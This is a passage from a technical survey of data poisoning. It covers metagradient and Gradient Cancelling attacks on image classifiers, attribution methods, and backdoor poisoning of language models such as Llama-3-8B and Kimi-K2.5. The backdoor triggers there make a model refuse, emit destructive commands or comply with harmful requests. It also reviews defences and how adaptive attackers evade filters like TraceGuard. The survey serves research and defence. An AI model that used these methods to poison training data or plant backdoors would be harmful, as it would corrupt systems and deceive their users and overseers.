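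For classifiers, even extreme poisons may not be enough. Consider logistic regression with two classes, and let s be the rate at which the clean loss would rise if all the parameters in θ′ grew in proportion. Growing them makes the model more confident, so s is positive for a model that is confidently wrong. The poisons have to supply an opposite rate of −s/ε on average. An example that the model classifies correctly with margin t supplies −t/(1 + eᵗ), which is never lower than about −0.28. Misclassified examples supply a positive rate, which makes matters worse. So the attacker can make θ′ a stationary point only if

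ε ≥ s / 0.28

A similar lower bound on the number of poisons holds for neural networks, but using that many doesn't guarantee success. The bad ResNet-18 that Lu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 was 21.7 points less accurate than the clean one. Reproducing it would take 1.29 poisons per clean image by the two-class formula. They found this formula a better guide in practice than the proven bound for ten classes, which is about a quarter as high. Both figures are far above a budget of 3%.

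Gradient Cancelling therefore could not reach its target with that budget, but it still lowered accuracy by 13.7 points. The bound applies to one set of parameters, and other sets can make the model just as inaccurate. Lu and colleagues accept this distinction in their published replies to reviewers, *ICML 2023 rebuttal*. In one of their experiments, they halved every parameter of a bad logistic regression model, which left all its predicted labels the same but made it less confident. This reduced the required share of poisons from 1.15 to 0.54. When they aimed for the halved model with a budget of 3%, accuracy fell by 44 points instead of 23.

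The table shows how many percentage points a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls. Each budget is a percentage of the clean data's size, so at 100%, half of the combined training set is poison.

| Attack | 3% budget | 10% budget | 100% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg attack | 5.5 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| Gradient matching, adapted | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Gradient Cancelling | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |

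### The metagradient attack on CIFAR-10

Engstrom and colleagues returned to the original bilevel objective. Their attack raises the validation loss directly, with no generator and no target model. They divided the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 into 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The victim was a ResNet-9 that trained for 12 epochs with a metasmooth routine. The attacker controlled the pixels and labels of 1,000 training examples. The attack works like this:

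1. Start with the 1,000 original images and their true labels.
2. Draw new initial parameters, shuffle the training data and train a model for the full 12 epochs.
3. Measure the model's loss on a random batch of validation images, and use REPLAY to compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the poisons.
4. Move each value in the poisons by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, according to the sign of its gradient.
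5. Bring any pixel outside the valid range back to the nearest valid value, and adjust the labels so that each is a proper probability distribution over the ten classes.
6. Repeat from step 2.

The attack ran for more than 800 updates. Training the model once takes 12 epochs, so one training run per update comes to about 9,600 epochs. If REPLAY needs four training runs per gradient, as in the earlier example of a 1,000-step run, the total is about 38,000 epochs, not counting the backward steps. MetaPoison needed about 8,900 epochs to craft poisons for one target. The metagradient attack was feasible mainly because a ResNet-9 is small and each training run was short.

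Poisoning one image in forty lowered test accuracy from 92.0% to 78.1%. Engstrom and colleagues also give 92.4% for the clean model, so the exact drop depends slightly on the baseline. Gradient Cancelling, which they ran for comparison, lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. They report that a very simple single-layer network trained on clean CIFAR-10 reaches 83.3%, so the poisoning lowered accuracy more than replacing the deep network with that simple model would.

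False labels alone are unlikely to explain this, since they had almost no effect on the ResNet-18 that Lu and colleagues attacked with a slightly larger budget. The optimised content of the poisons must have caused most of the effect, although Engstrom and colleagues did not run a version with fixed labels to measure how much the labels added.

### Why Gradient Cancelling did so much worse

Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy by 13.7 points in the test by Lu and colleagues, who introduced it, and by 0.8 points in the test by Engstrom and colleagues, who attribute the difference to their requirement that every poison be a valid colour image. Lu and colleagues allowed pixel values that no image file can store. As the one-parameter example suggests, Gradient Cancelling depends on extreme values when the budget is small.

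This probably explains part of the gap, but it may not explain all of it. Lu and colleagues also tested their attack on MNIST with the poisons clipped to the range of the clean data. With a 3% budget, clipping reduced the damage from 22.8 points to 11.3 for logistic regression, from 6.1 to 3.3 for a fully connected network, and from 9.6 to 5.9 for a convolutional network. It therefore removed about 40% to 50% of the damage, but it would have to remove 94% to account for the whole gap on CIFAR-10.

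Clipping may simply do more harm with colour photographs than with digits. The two tests also differed in network and training length. Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 until it converged, which suits an attack designed to create a stationary point. Engstrom and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 for 12 epochs, and it may never have got close to such a point. The metagradient attack was clearly stronger under those conditions, but its seventeenfold lead may not hold for other networks and longer training.

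The comparison also doesn't show how much an exact gradient helps, because Gradient Cancelling uses no gradient through training. A cleaner test would replace REPLAY with truncated unrolling or implicit differentiation and keep the network, budget and number of updates the same. The Stackelberg attack comes closest, since it raises the same validation loss with an approximate gradient. But its poisons kept their labels and came from a generator, and its victim was a larger network.

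### How far the result carries over

Each update to the poisons used new initial parameters and a new data order, so over hundreds of updates the attack approximately maximised the average loss over random runs, rather than the loss of one particular run. MetaPoison averages over 24 surrogate models in each update, whereas this attack uses one new model per update and averages across updates. Each new model also served as a test of the current poisons on a run they had not been optimised for, and the accuracy figures come from test images that the attack never used.

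About three quarters of the damage also carried over to the corresponding standard training routine, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. An attacker can therefore compute gradients through a training routine where they are well behaved and use the resulting poisoned data against another.

The two routines were similar, however, and the test doesn't show what would happen with an unfamiliar architecture or much longer training. Lu and colleagues found that how well the Stackelberg attack transferred depended heavily on the surrogate. Poisons crafted against a convolutional network worked on all three of their MNIST models, while those crafted against either of the two simpler models did much less harm to the other models.

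The attacker in this experiment also had powers that few real attackers would have:

- They knew the other 39,000 training images and how the victim would train on them.
- They could set the labels, including labels that divide their probability among several classes. Most image datasets store a single class per image, so an outsider could not normally supply such a label.
- They could change the pixels as much as they liked. The resulting images look visibly altered, and a person who inspected them would have good reason to remove them.

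The attacker replaced existing examples, which would normally require access to the victim's database, instead of adding new ones. This choice probably mattered less. When Lu and colleagues tested Gradient Cancelling on MNIST, replacing random clean images lowered accuracy by at most 0.25 points more than adding the poisons to the full dataset. An attacker might gain more by replacing the most useful clean images, but Engstrom and colleagues did not try to choose those either.

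The experiment is best understood as a worst case. It shows that 2.5% of the data can be enough to ruin a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and that gradient ascent can find such data. It is much weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with small changes to images that keep their correct labels. MetaPoison and gradient matching worked under those limits, but only for a few targets at a time.

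### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of the attack or a version on a dataset the size of ImageNet. The closest recent attack, by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, targets small regression models. Most researchers who have taken up exact metagradients use them for purposes other than attack, as in *GUILD* and *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*.

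*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), another such project, provides some evidence about transfer. It tests models that offer differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single training example can affect the result. An auditor adds examples called canaries to the training data and tries to tell from the finished model which canaries it was trained on. The more often the auditor is right, the weaker the model's privacy must be. Using metagradients to design the canaries improved the auditor's estimate several times over in some cases.

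They optimised the canaries on a small network with ordinary training. The canaries still worked on larger networks trained with DP-SGD, a method that limits each example's gradient and adds random noise to the updates. These networks differ more from the one used for optimisation than the victims Engstrom and colleagues tested, and DP-SGD is designed to suppress the influence a poisoner needs. But a canary only has to leave a detectable trace in the model, not change its predictions on other images, so its success is weak evidence that poisons meant to reduce accuracy would also transfer.

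Exact metagradients also work on models much larger than a ResNet-9. Engstrom and colleagues used them to choose fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, by adjusting how often each of 270,679 examples appeared. Compared with training on all the examples, training on the selected data raised accuracy by 1.5 points on reasoning tasks and by 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge.

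For a large-scale attack, the number of gradients may be a bigger obstacle than the compute each one takes. The CIFAR-10 attack ran for hundreds of metagradient updates, whereas another data-selection experiment, on images paired with text, needed only a few to beat earlier methods. The updates must also happen one after another, because each gradient depends on the poisons from the previous update. If training the victim model takes a day, 800 updates would take more than two years, even if computing each gradient took no longer than one training run.

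## Whether attack success shows that attribution is accurate

An attack can succeed using a gradient whose direction is only roughly right, so a successful attack is weaker evidence of accurate attribution than a direct test of the attribution method's predictions.

### Predicting the effect of deleting data

Ilyas and Engstrom tested predictions made from exact metagradients. Their method, MAGIC, uses REPLAY to compute the influence function exactly for one test example at a time. They tried it on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and on two fine-tuned language models, GPT-2 (125 million parameters) and Gemma-2B.

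With a random 1% of the training data deleted, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for the ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. Two earlier methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, scored about 0.25 on the ResNet-9 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. EK-FAC uses the influence-function formula with an approximation of the curvature matrix H that takes less compute. TRAK replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. Neither method follows the steps of training. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, which a high score doesn't require, while the other two methods' predictions were wrong by at least an order of magnitude.

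A gradient through training can be very accurate, at least under favourable conditions, such as when the change to the data is small. MAGIC computes the derivative once, with all the data present, so it can't account for how the effect of one example changes as others are removed. Its score was lower for this reason when Ilyas and Engstrom deleted 20% of the data.

The training routine also has to respond smoothly to the data weights. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that without smoothness, no method that adds up individual effects can predict well. They found that they could easily get smoothness by training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. But MAGIC then can't measure the influence of the data from those first steps.

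Finally, they fixed the initial parameters and the data order. MAGIC's formula deletes an example by setting its weight to zero, so every other example keeps its place in the order. In ordinary retraining with a fixed batch size, however, removing even a few examples can shift the step at which each remaining one appears, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. The new run may then end at a very different solution, even with the same seed.

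Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore want attribution to predict how the whole range of possible trained models would change. They found that influence functions are better at this than at predicting a single run, so the score of 0.25 may understate how useful EK-FAC would be against a victim who trains with a new seed. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging accurate single-run predictions over many seeds also predicts the average accurately, but requires a separate metagradient for each seed. The metagradient attack on CIFAR-10 did something similar by drawing a new seed for every update.

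Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that if training settles at a local minimum, and some other conditions hold, the derivative from unrolling approaches the influence function plus an extra component. This component lies in directions where the loss is flat, and it can depend on the whole training run. Large networks have many flat directions, so following the run may matter even after long training.

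MAGIC needs a new metagradient for every test example, and each one takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. This suits an attacker, who has a single objective, better than a researcher who wants to explain thousands of outputs. Juhan Bae and co-workers introduced SOURCE, a method that needs less computation, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024). SOURCE starts from the same recurrence as MAGIC but approximates the result by dividing training into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature within each as roughly constant. Ilyas and Engstrom did not include SOURCE in their comparison, so the low scores of EK-FAC and TRAK don't show how well it would do.

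### How accurate an attacker's gradient has to be

Let g be the true gradient of the attacker's objective f, and let h be the attacker's estimate of it. If f is β-smooth, a step of size η along h raises f by at least

η(g·h) − (β/2)η²|h|²

The first term is the gain if f were a straight line, and the second is the most that curvature can take away. As noted earlier, a small enough step raises f if the angle between g and h is less than 90 degrees. With the best choice of η, the guaranteed gain is

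cos²(angle) × |g|² / (2β)

For an exact gradient the cosine is 1. The squared cosine is therefore the share of the guaranteed gain that an inexact gradient keeps.

The linear datamodeling score can be roughly converted to the angle between h and g. If the model's output is linear in the data weights and researchers delete random groups of equal size, the correlation between predicted and true changes equals the correlation between the estimated and true influences of individual examples. This correlation is the cosine of the angle between h and g, apart from any constant that all the influences share. At a score of 0.96, the angle is about 16 degrees and 92% of the guaranteed gain remains. At 0.25, the angle is about 76 degrees and 6% remains.

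An attacker can make up for a bad estimate by taking more steps, provided they retrain the model and compute a new estimate each time. Take the objective f = −½|z|², which is highest at z = 0, and suppose that every estimate is off by 76 degrees. With the best step size, an exact gradient would bring z to zero in one step, while one of these estimates brings it only 3% closer. A hundred steps, each with a new estimate, cover 96% of the distance.

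If training is not metasmooth, β is very large, so even an exact gradient guarantees almost no progress. An attack can therefore fail with an accurate gradient, and it can also succeed with an inaccurate one.

An attack that clearly beats random changes of the same size must still contain real information about how the model responds to its data. In a space of three million pixel values, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0006 with the true gradient, which keeps less than a millionth of the guaranteed gain. But the attack's success doesn't show whether its angle to the true gradient was 16 degrees or 76.

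### Infusion

Rosser and colleagues based their attack, Infusion, on EK-FAC, one of the two methods that predicted poorly in the tests by Ilyas and Engstrom. They trained a small ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs, then tried to make it assign a chosen test image to a chosen class:

1. Use EK-FAC to find the 100 training images that most reduce the model's probability for the target class.
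2. Compute how changes to their pixels would affect that probability, and adjust the images in 50 small steps.
3. Go back to the model as it was after nine epochs, and train it for the tenth epoch on data that include the edited images.

The experiment included 2,000 trials, pairing each of 200 test images with all ten classes as targets. The probability of the target class rose in every trial, by 23 percentage points on average. The model predicted the target class in 37% of trials, up from 10% before the attack. It started at 10% because one of the ten targets for each image was the class the model already predicted. In the other 1,800 trials, the attack changed the prediction to the target class 547 times (30%).

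EK-FAC clearly gave useful information. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, and the attack was much less effective when Rosser and colleagues edited randomly chosen images. But an attacker who could mislabel images would usually have done better without any gradient, by replacing the same 100 images with copies of the test image under the wrong label.

The attack alone does not establish Rosser and colleagues' claim that influence estimates are accurate for this task, because a rise in probability is an easy test to pass. However, the attack experiments used different networks and training routines from the experiments in which EK-FAC scored 0.25, so EK-FAC may have been more accurate in the attack.

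The short retraining probably also helped the attack. The victim began the last epoch with parameters close to those at which EK-FAC had estimated the gradient, and the parameters had little time to change. When Rosser and colleagues retrained for longer, up to the full ten epochs from scratch, the effect shrank. A real victim would usually be trained on the poisons from the start.

Infusion also transferred only weakly between the ResNet and a simpler convolutional network. Poisons made using the simpler network worked better on the ResNet than poisons made using the ResNet worked on the simpler network.

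The results on language were weaker still. In one experiment, a small model learned to encrypt text by shifting each letter a given number of places. Rosser and colleagues edited the numerical representations of the training text directly, which a real attacker could not do. In one example they examined closely, the edits made the wrong shift more likely, but the model still gave the right one a high probability.

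Another attack tried to make an eight-million-parameter model trained on children's stories predict one animal where it would normally predict another. The attack edited 100 of the 64,000 stories used in the last 1,000 training steps, changing about a tenth of the text in each. The target animal usually became more likely, and by more than the other animals did, but the model's top prediction changed in only about 0.1% of the relevant places. An estimate can correctly identify edits that make the target more likely, even if the increase is too small to change most predictions.

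### Choosing poisons by their scores

Influence scores did much worse in experiments where the attacker selected poisons instead of editing them. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B on clean data plus a few poisons that planted a backdoor. Depending on the task, the trigger was meant to make the model refuse harmless requests, output a destructive command, or agree to harmful requests. The attacker chose which requests from a pool of 800 or 900 would carry the trigger and the unwanted response. With everything else fixed, this choice moved the attack success rate from 3% to 80%.

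Testing every possible set is out of the question, since there are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine poisons from 900. An attacker with influence scores can rate each candidate separately, add up the scores in each set, and fine-tune on the highest-ranked sets to see which works best. Muhamed and colleagues developed an alternative called SAILS, which learns to judge whole sets:

1. Fine-tune the victim model on 500 random sets, and measure how strongly each one plants the backdoor.
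2. Train a small language model to predict that measurement from the text of the whole set.
3. Use it to score 500,000 other sets, and fine-tune the victim model on ten of them, mostly those with the best scores.
4. Add the new measurements to the small model's training data, and repeat from step 2.

The table shows attack success rates when each method could use 1,500 fine-tuning runs. The influence method, the strongest of those tested, combines TRAK with a measure of how similar the candidates are to the test prompts.

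| Method | Refusal | Command | Harmful compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |
| Best influence method | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |

On average, the influence method did no better than trying random sets. The figures for SAILS slightly favour it because they use the best search strategy for each task. With one strategy for all three tasks, its average would be about 72%, still well ahead.

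Muhamed and colleagues also enlarged the pool of candidates available to the attacker from 900 to 50,000, using a smaller model, SmolLM-360M. TRAK's scores for the selected sets rose, but the sets' success rate fell from 36% to 16%. With SAILS, the success rate rose from 60% to 68% on the same pools.

A larger pool gives the attacker more chances to pick candidates whose scores are too high. But if the errors were random and moderate in size, the top-scoring candidates should still get better as the pool grows. A fall in attack success suggests that the highest scores were especially unreliable, or that the chosen poisons duplicated one another's effects.

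### Wrong scores and interacting examples

Muhamed and colleagues distinguish two reasons why choosing examples by their scores can fail. The scores may be wrong about the individual examples, or they may be right but not sum to the examples' combined effect because the examples interact.

The rank correlation between TRAK's scores and the effects measured by fine-tuning on each candidate alone was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for the command and −0.17 for harmful compliance. On harmful compliance, high scores therefore tended to go to weak poisons. The ten sets TRAK ranked highest for that task all failed completely, while random sets succeeded 28% of the time on average.

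TRAK's scores also seem to contain little information about the particular model. The researchers computed the scores separately for ten models and tested the poisons chosen for each model on all the others. For every model and task, some other model's poisons worked better than the model's own. By chance, a model's own poisons would have worked best in about three of the thirty cases.

Interactions between examples caused attacks to fail even when the examples' individual scores were perfectly accurate. On the refusal task, the four examples that were strongest alone achieved 49% success when combined, while another set of four achieved 76%. Four copies of the single best example achieved 0%. The better set's success also rose sharply as it grew, from 0% with two examples to 33% with three and 76% with four.

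To describe interactions, let uᵢ be 1 if the attacker includes example i and 0 otherwise. The strength of a set can then be written as

R = c + Σ aᵢuᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + …

where c is the result with no poisons, aᵢ is the effect of example i alone, and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of using i and j together. A negative bᵢⱼ means that the two examples are partly redundant, and a positive one means that they reinforce each other. Methods that add up individual scores leave out the b terms. If two examples have an effect of 1 each and another two have an effect of 0.9 each, such a method prefers the first pair, even if the second pair is far stronger in combination.

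Redundancy among the chosen examples seems to explain much of the failure on the refusal task. In a larger version of the task with nine poisons, sets chosen purely by TRAK score succeeded 3–6% of the time. When Muhamed and colleagues also penalised similarity between the chosen examples, the best result rose to 76%, close to the 80% that SAILS achieved. On the command task, the same penalty reached 49%, compared with 69% for SAILS. The 76% and 49% figures are the best results from many combinations of penalty and pool size, so they probably overstate what an attacker could expect from a single attempt.

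### Would exact metagradients have done better?

Muhamed and colleagues' results are strong evidence against choosing poisons with cheap influence scores, but weaker evidence against attacks with metagradients. Their influence scores came from fixed reference models, whereas metagradient descent retrains and recomputes its estimate after every update. The derivative of R with respect to uᵢ is

aᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼuⱼ

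Before the attacker adds any poisons, every uⱼ is zero, and the derivative contains only the individual effect aᵢ. Once other poisons are in the training data, the derivative also includes their interactions with example i. Metagradient descent adjusts all the poisons together, so each new gradient includes the interactions among the current poisons.

One of the paper's comparisons supports this argument. A greedy method built each set one example at a time, measuring every possible addition by fine-tuning the model. It never learned to judge whole sets, but it averaged 78%, about the same as SAILS with 1,500 runs. It needed 1,600 to 4,500 runs per task. An attacker with accurate measurements can therefore handle many interactions between examples, provided they repeat the measurements as the set changes.

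Recomputing a score without retraining the model is less reliable. In another test, Muhamed and colleagues edited the text of one poison word by word and recomputed its TRAK score after each edit on the same model. The score roughly doubled on all three tasks. The attack's success rate rose from 38% to 69% for refusal but stayed between 9% and 13% on the other two tasks.

None of the influence methods tested in the paper was an exact metagradient. The appendix describes simple gradient comparisons, many versions of TRAK, influence functions with approximate curvature, and adaptations of gradient matching and Gradient Cancelling. The method closest to following the training run was a short simulation that added one candidate to the clean data, trained for one or five steps, and measured the result. In the larger version of the tasks, where the victim trained for 100 steps, sets chosen with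 the one-step simulation averaged 15% and those chosen with the five-step simulation averaged 31%. The improvement suggests that following more of the run helps, but the best of ten random sets did slightly better, at 34%.

Exact metagradients would probably have given better scores for individual examples, since MAGIC predicts the effects of deletions well. But Muhamed and colleagues, who include Ilyas, who developed MAGIC with Engstrom, point out that exact metagradients would not have removed the interactions. MAGIC may also be less accurate in this setting. It did best when predicting the effect of removing a random 1% of a large dataset, whereas here a few coordinated examples, which the model sees 50 or 100 times, plant a new behaviour.

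The success rate is also a poor measure of the gradient's accuracy because it can change abruptly. After Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data, the poison sets chosen by SAILS stopped working when every training step used all the data. With small random batches, the same sets still succeeded up to 71% of the time on some seeds, so how the attacker chose them can't explain the difference.

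A strong attack need not involve attribution. Muhamed and colleagues applied SAILS to Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a commercial fine-tuning service that gave them no access to gradients. With two poisons and 200 fine-tuning runs, they reached a success rate of 72%, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random pairs.

### Rewriting influential examples

In the rewriting experiments by Luo and colleagues, influence scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite but poorly predicted the effect of deleting or reweighting them. Every run used the same data order, so reshuffling can't explain the poor predictions.

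The sign of an influence score is supposed to show whether an example encourages or discourages a behaviour. It mattered surprisingly little for rewriting responses. The table shows how often each model declined to answer unanswerable questions after Luo and colleagues replaced 2.5% of the training responses with ones that declined.

| Model | No rewriting | Random examples | Most positive scores | Most negative scores |
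|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Examples from either end of the ranking were better targets than random ones. Luo and colleagues found that both ends contained many questions related to unanswerability. The examples with negative scores often had confident answers, so rewriting their responses could change more of what the model learned.

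Relevance doesn't fully explain the attacks' success, though. Selecting examples by how strongly the model's internal representation indicated that a question was unanswerable worked about as well as using influence scores when the examples were rewritten to discourage declining to answer, but much less well when they were rewritten to encourage it. On OLMo2-1B, EK-FAC influence scores also led to larger and longer-lasting effects than TRAK or simple comparisons of gradients.

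In a similar test on the refusal of harmful requests, about half of the attack's effect came from the edit itself rather than from attribution. Luo and colleagues rewrote training responses for OLMo2-7B to discourage refusal, then measured the model on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Its score fell from 0.84 to 0.42 when they rewrote the examples with the most positive influence, and to 0.63 when they rewrote random examples, which requires no attribution. Deleting the influential examples or doubling their weight changed the score by less than 0.03.

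These experiments used EK-FAC, so they don't show that exact metagradients would also fail to predict the effects of deletion. They also measured whether the model declines to answer, which is harder to predict than the loss on a test example because a small change in the model's probabilities may leave its answer unchanged. A fairer test of trajectory-aware attribution would use exact metagradients to choose which examples to delete, then measure both the loss and the model's behaviour.

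## Trials of defences that filter data or change training

A defender can try to stop poisoning by filtering the data, training in a way that makes poisons less effective, splitting the data among several models that vote, or restricting where the data come from. None of these requires working out which examples caused a particular prediction.

Trials of these defences can be misleading if the attacker did not know about them. Poisons crafted for ordinary training often fail under any other procedure, so a fair test lets the attacker craft new poisons with the defence in mind, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

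An attacker who differentiates through training can adapt to a defence by treating it as part of the training procedure. This is easiest when the defence changes each training step smoothly. Filters are harder to include because they either keep an example or drop it, and a small edit to the example usually doesn't change that decision. The attacker can instead add a penalty for looking suspicious, like the detection risk in the stealthy attacks on regression models. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, point out that an attacker can use any filter's measure of anomaly to avoid that filter.

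### Removing examples that stand out

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) compared several defences against gradient matching. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on 100 published versions of CIFAR-10, each containing 500 poisoned images whose pixel values were changed by at most 8.

| Defence | Attack success | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
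| None | 45% | 95.0% | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 93.0% | 3 h 22 min |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.9% | 2 h 33 min |
| Clipped, noisy gradients | 2% | 80.7% | 1 h 23 min |
| EPIC, 10% setting | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 20% setting | 1.0% | 89.7% | 1 h 35 min |

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are older filters that look for unusual groups in a network's internal representations. EPIC, the paper's own method, drops examples during training. After some epochs of ordinary training, it picks a share of each class (10% or 20% here) as representatives, chosen so that every example's gradient is close to a representative's. It then drops any representative with no other examples attached to it, and repeats the process every few epochs.

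The method relies on the observation that an attack needs only some of its poisons. When Yang and colleagues tried different subsets of the 500 poisons, about 8% were enough for the attack to succeed. During training, the gradients of these effective poisons moved towards the target's gradient from different starting points, so they resembled neither the gradients of their own class nor one another.

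EPIC also cut the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor version of gradient matching, from 79% to 12%, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 94.4% to 88.3%.

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they took their gradient-matching poisons from datasets that others had made without EPIC in mind. They argue that an adaptive attacker would need effective poisons with similar gradients throughout training, which would take a lot of computation to craft, but they leave one way of crafting them to future work.

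### TraceGuard

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, propose a filter based on what an attacker cannot hide without weakening the attack. A small set of poisons has to change a model that also trains on far more clean data, so the poisons must push together towards one target. To a first approximation, a successful attack satisfies

κ ≤ R + ε · Σ I(z)

Here κ is the smallest increase in the target behaviour that counts as success, and ε is the share of poisons in the data. I(z) is the combined effect on that behaviour of poisons that share a pattern z, such as a trigger phrase. R covers everything else, including interactions between examples. If R is smaller than κ, I(z) must be positive for at least one pattern.

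This argument is compatible with the finding that effective poisons are isolated, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose 40 poisons have gradients of equal length, each with a cosine of 0.2 to the target's gradient and otherwise pointing in unrelated directions. Any two of these gradients have a cosine of only 0.04 to each other, so the poisons look isolated. But the sum of all 40 has a cosine of 0.79 to the target's gradient, because the shared parts add up while the rest largely cancels.

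The example also shows a gap in the argument, because the poisons need a combined influence that a filter may not be able to detect. Li and colleagues accept that whether a filter can detect it is an empirical question. The assumption about R is also strong, since interactions largely decided which sets of poisons worked in the backdoor experiments with SAILS. An attacker can also use many patterns to make the push from each one small.

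TraceGuard filters collections of paired images and texts. It uses pretrained encoders, which turn each image or text into a vector, rather than measuring gradients in the victim model. It checks, for example, whether similar images have similar captions, how often a phrase recurs, and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit better with those of similar images. It removes examples that rank as suspicious in several ways, and chooses how many to remove without knowing the number of poisons.

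Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed on average 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. The next-best filter at finding poisons removed 46.9% of them and 23.0% of the clean examples. For models trained on the data that TraceGuard kept, attack success was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases.

However, a few missed poisons can be enough for an attack to succeed. The filter found 91% of the poisons from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack succeeded 94% of the time. For three other attacks, filtering lowered performance on clean tasks by 10 to 19 points. For two of them, the drop was about as large when Li and colleagues removed only poisons, so removing clean data by mistake doesn't explain it. When the data contained no poisons, the filter still removed 5–10% of it if it came from a single source and 20% if it came from a mixture of sources.

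Li and colleagues tested attackers who knew exactly how the filter worked and varied the images, the wording or both. For the BadCLIP++ attack, varying the images and using four alternative wordings reduced the share of poisons detected from 100% to 1%. But the attack's success rate with no defence also fell, from 87% to 8%, as expected from their argument. For Text-Guided Backdoor, using two alternative wordings reduced detection from 100% to 13%, while the undefended attack remained about as strong. After filtering, it succeeded 16% of the time instead of 1.6%. Results for this attack varied a lot between seeds, but they show that hiding the poisons doesn't always weaken the attack much.

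The adaptive attackers optimised images against the filter's encoders, not through the victim's training. The 19 attacks didn't include MetaPoison, gradient matching or the metagradient attack, so the trial gives little evidence of how well TraceGuard would work against them.

### Strong augmentation

Changing the training procedure can reduce the effect of poisons without identifying them. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tried several kinds of augmentation:

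- Mixup blends two or more images and their labels.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area.
- Cutout blanks out a random patch.
- MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

The defences were tested against gradient matching with a poisoning budget of 1% and a pixel limit of 16. The adaptive attacker trained the surrogate model with the same defence that the victim used.

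| Training | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Clipped gradients, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

The strongest augmentation reduced accuracy by about 6 points, despite the paper's title. Augmentation that hardly affected accuracy still let the adaptive attack succeed at least 60% of the time. The attacker could probably have done better. Mixup blends images, which is a smooth operation, so an attacker could also apply it to the poisons at every update and differentiate through it, as gradient matching already does with crops and flips.

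CutMix did better against a simple backdoor triggered by a small patch, because cutting up images often breaks the patch. When every training image of one class carried the patch, CutMix lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 36% and raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports a drop in success rate from 98.3% to 14.1% in a similar test. The attacker in these tests did not optimise the patch to survive CutMix.

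### Limiting gradients

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisons often have larger gradients than clean examples, pointing in different directions. They therefore tested DP-SGD, which shortens long gradients and adds noise, as a defence.

Shortening gradients, with or without added noise, usually made a single poison much less effective. In a feature-collision attack on a CIFAR-10 network, shortening gradients reduced the attack's success rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. A different setting with added noise gave about the same protection, and the network lost 15% of its accuracy. Shortening gradients alone was less effective when the attacker could use several poisons. On a dataset of shopping records, the attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time,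 although the attacker needed about five poisons on average instead of one. Adding noise as well lowered the success rate.

The results were also mixed for accuracy-degrading attacks on a linear classifier. Against an attack that used false labels, the defence cut the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Against a stronger attack it gave no benefit, and one setting increased the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. Shortening gradients limits the size of each example's gradient but not its direction, so many poisons with gradients in similar directions can still shift the model's parameters.

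These attacks neither differentiated through training nor adapted to the defence. Borgnia and colleagues also tested an adaptive version of gradient matching, which ignored the gradient shortening and the noise when computing derivatives. Even with this rough approximation, success rose from 1% to 40%. An attacker using exact metagradients could include both operations in the derivatives, since REPLAY can reproduce the noise on every repetition and shortening a gradient is differentiable almost everywhere.

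### Training against simulated poisons

Geiping and colleagues had the defender run a small poisoning attack during every training step:

1. Split the batch at random, with about three quarters of the images as simulated poisons and the rest as targets.
2. As the attacker's label for all the targets, choose the most common label among the simulated poisons.
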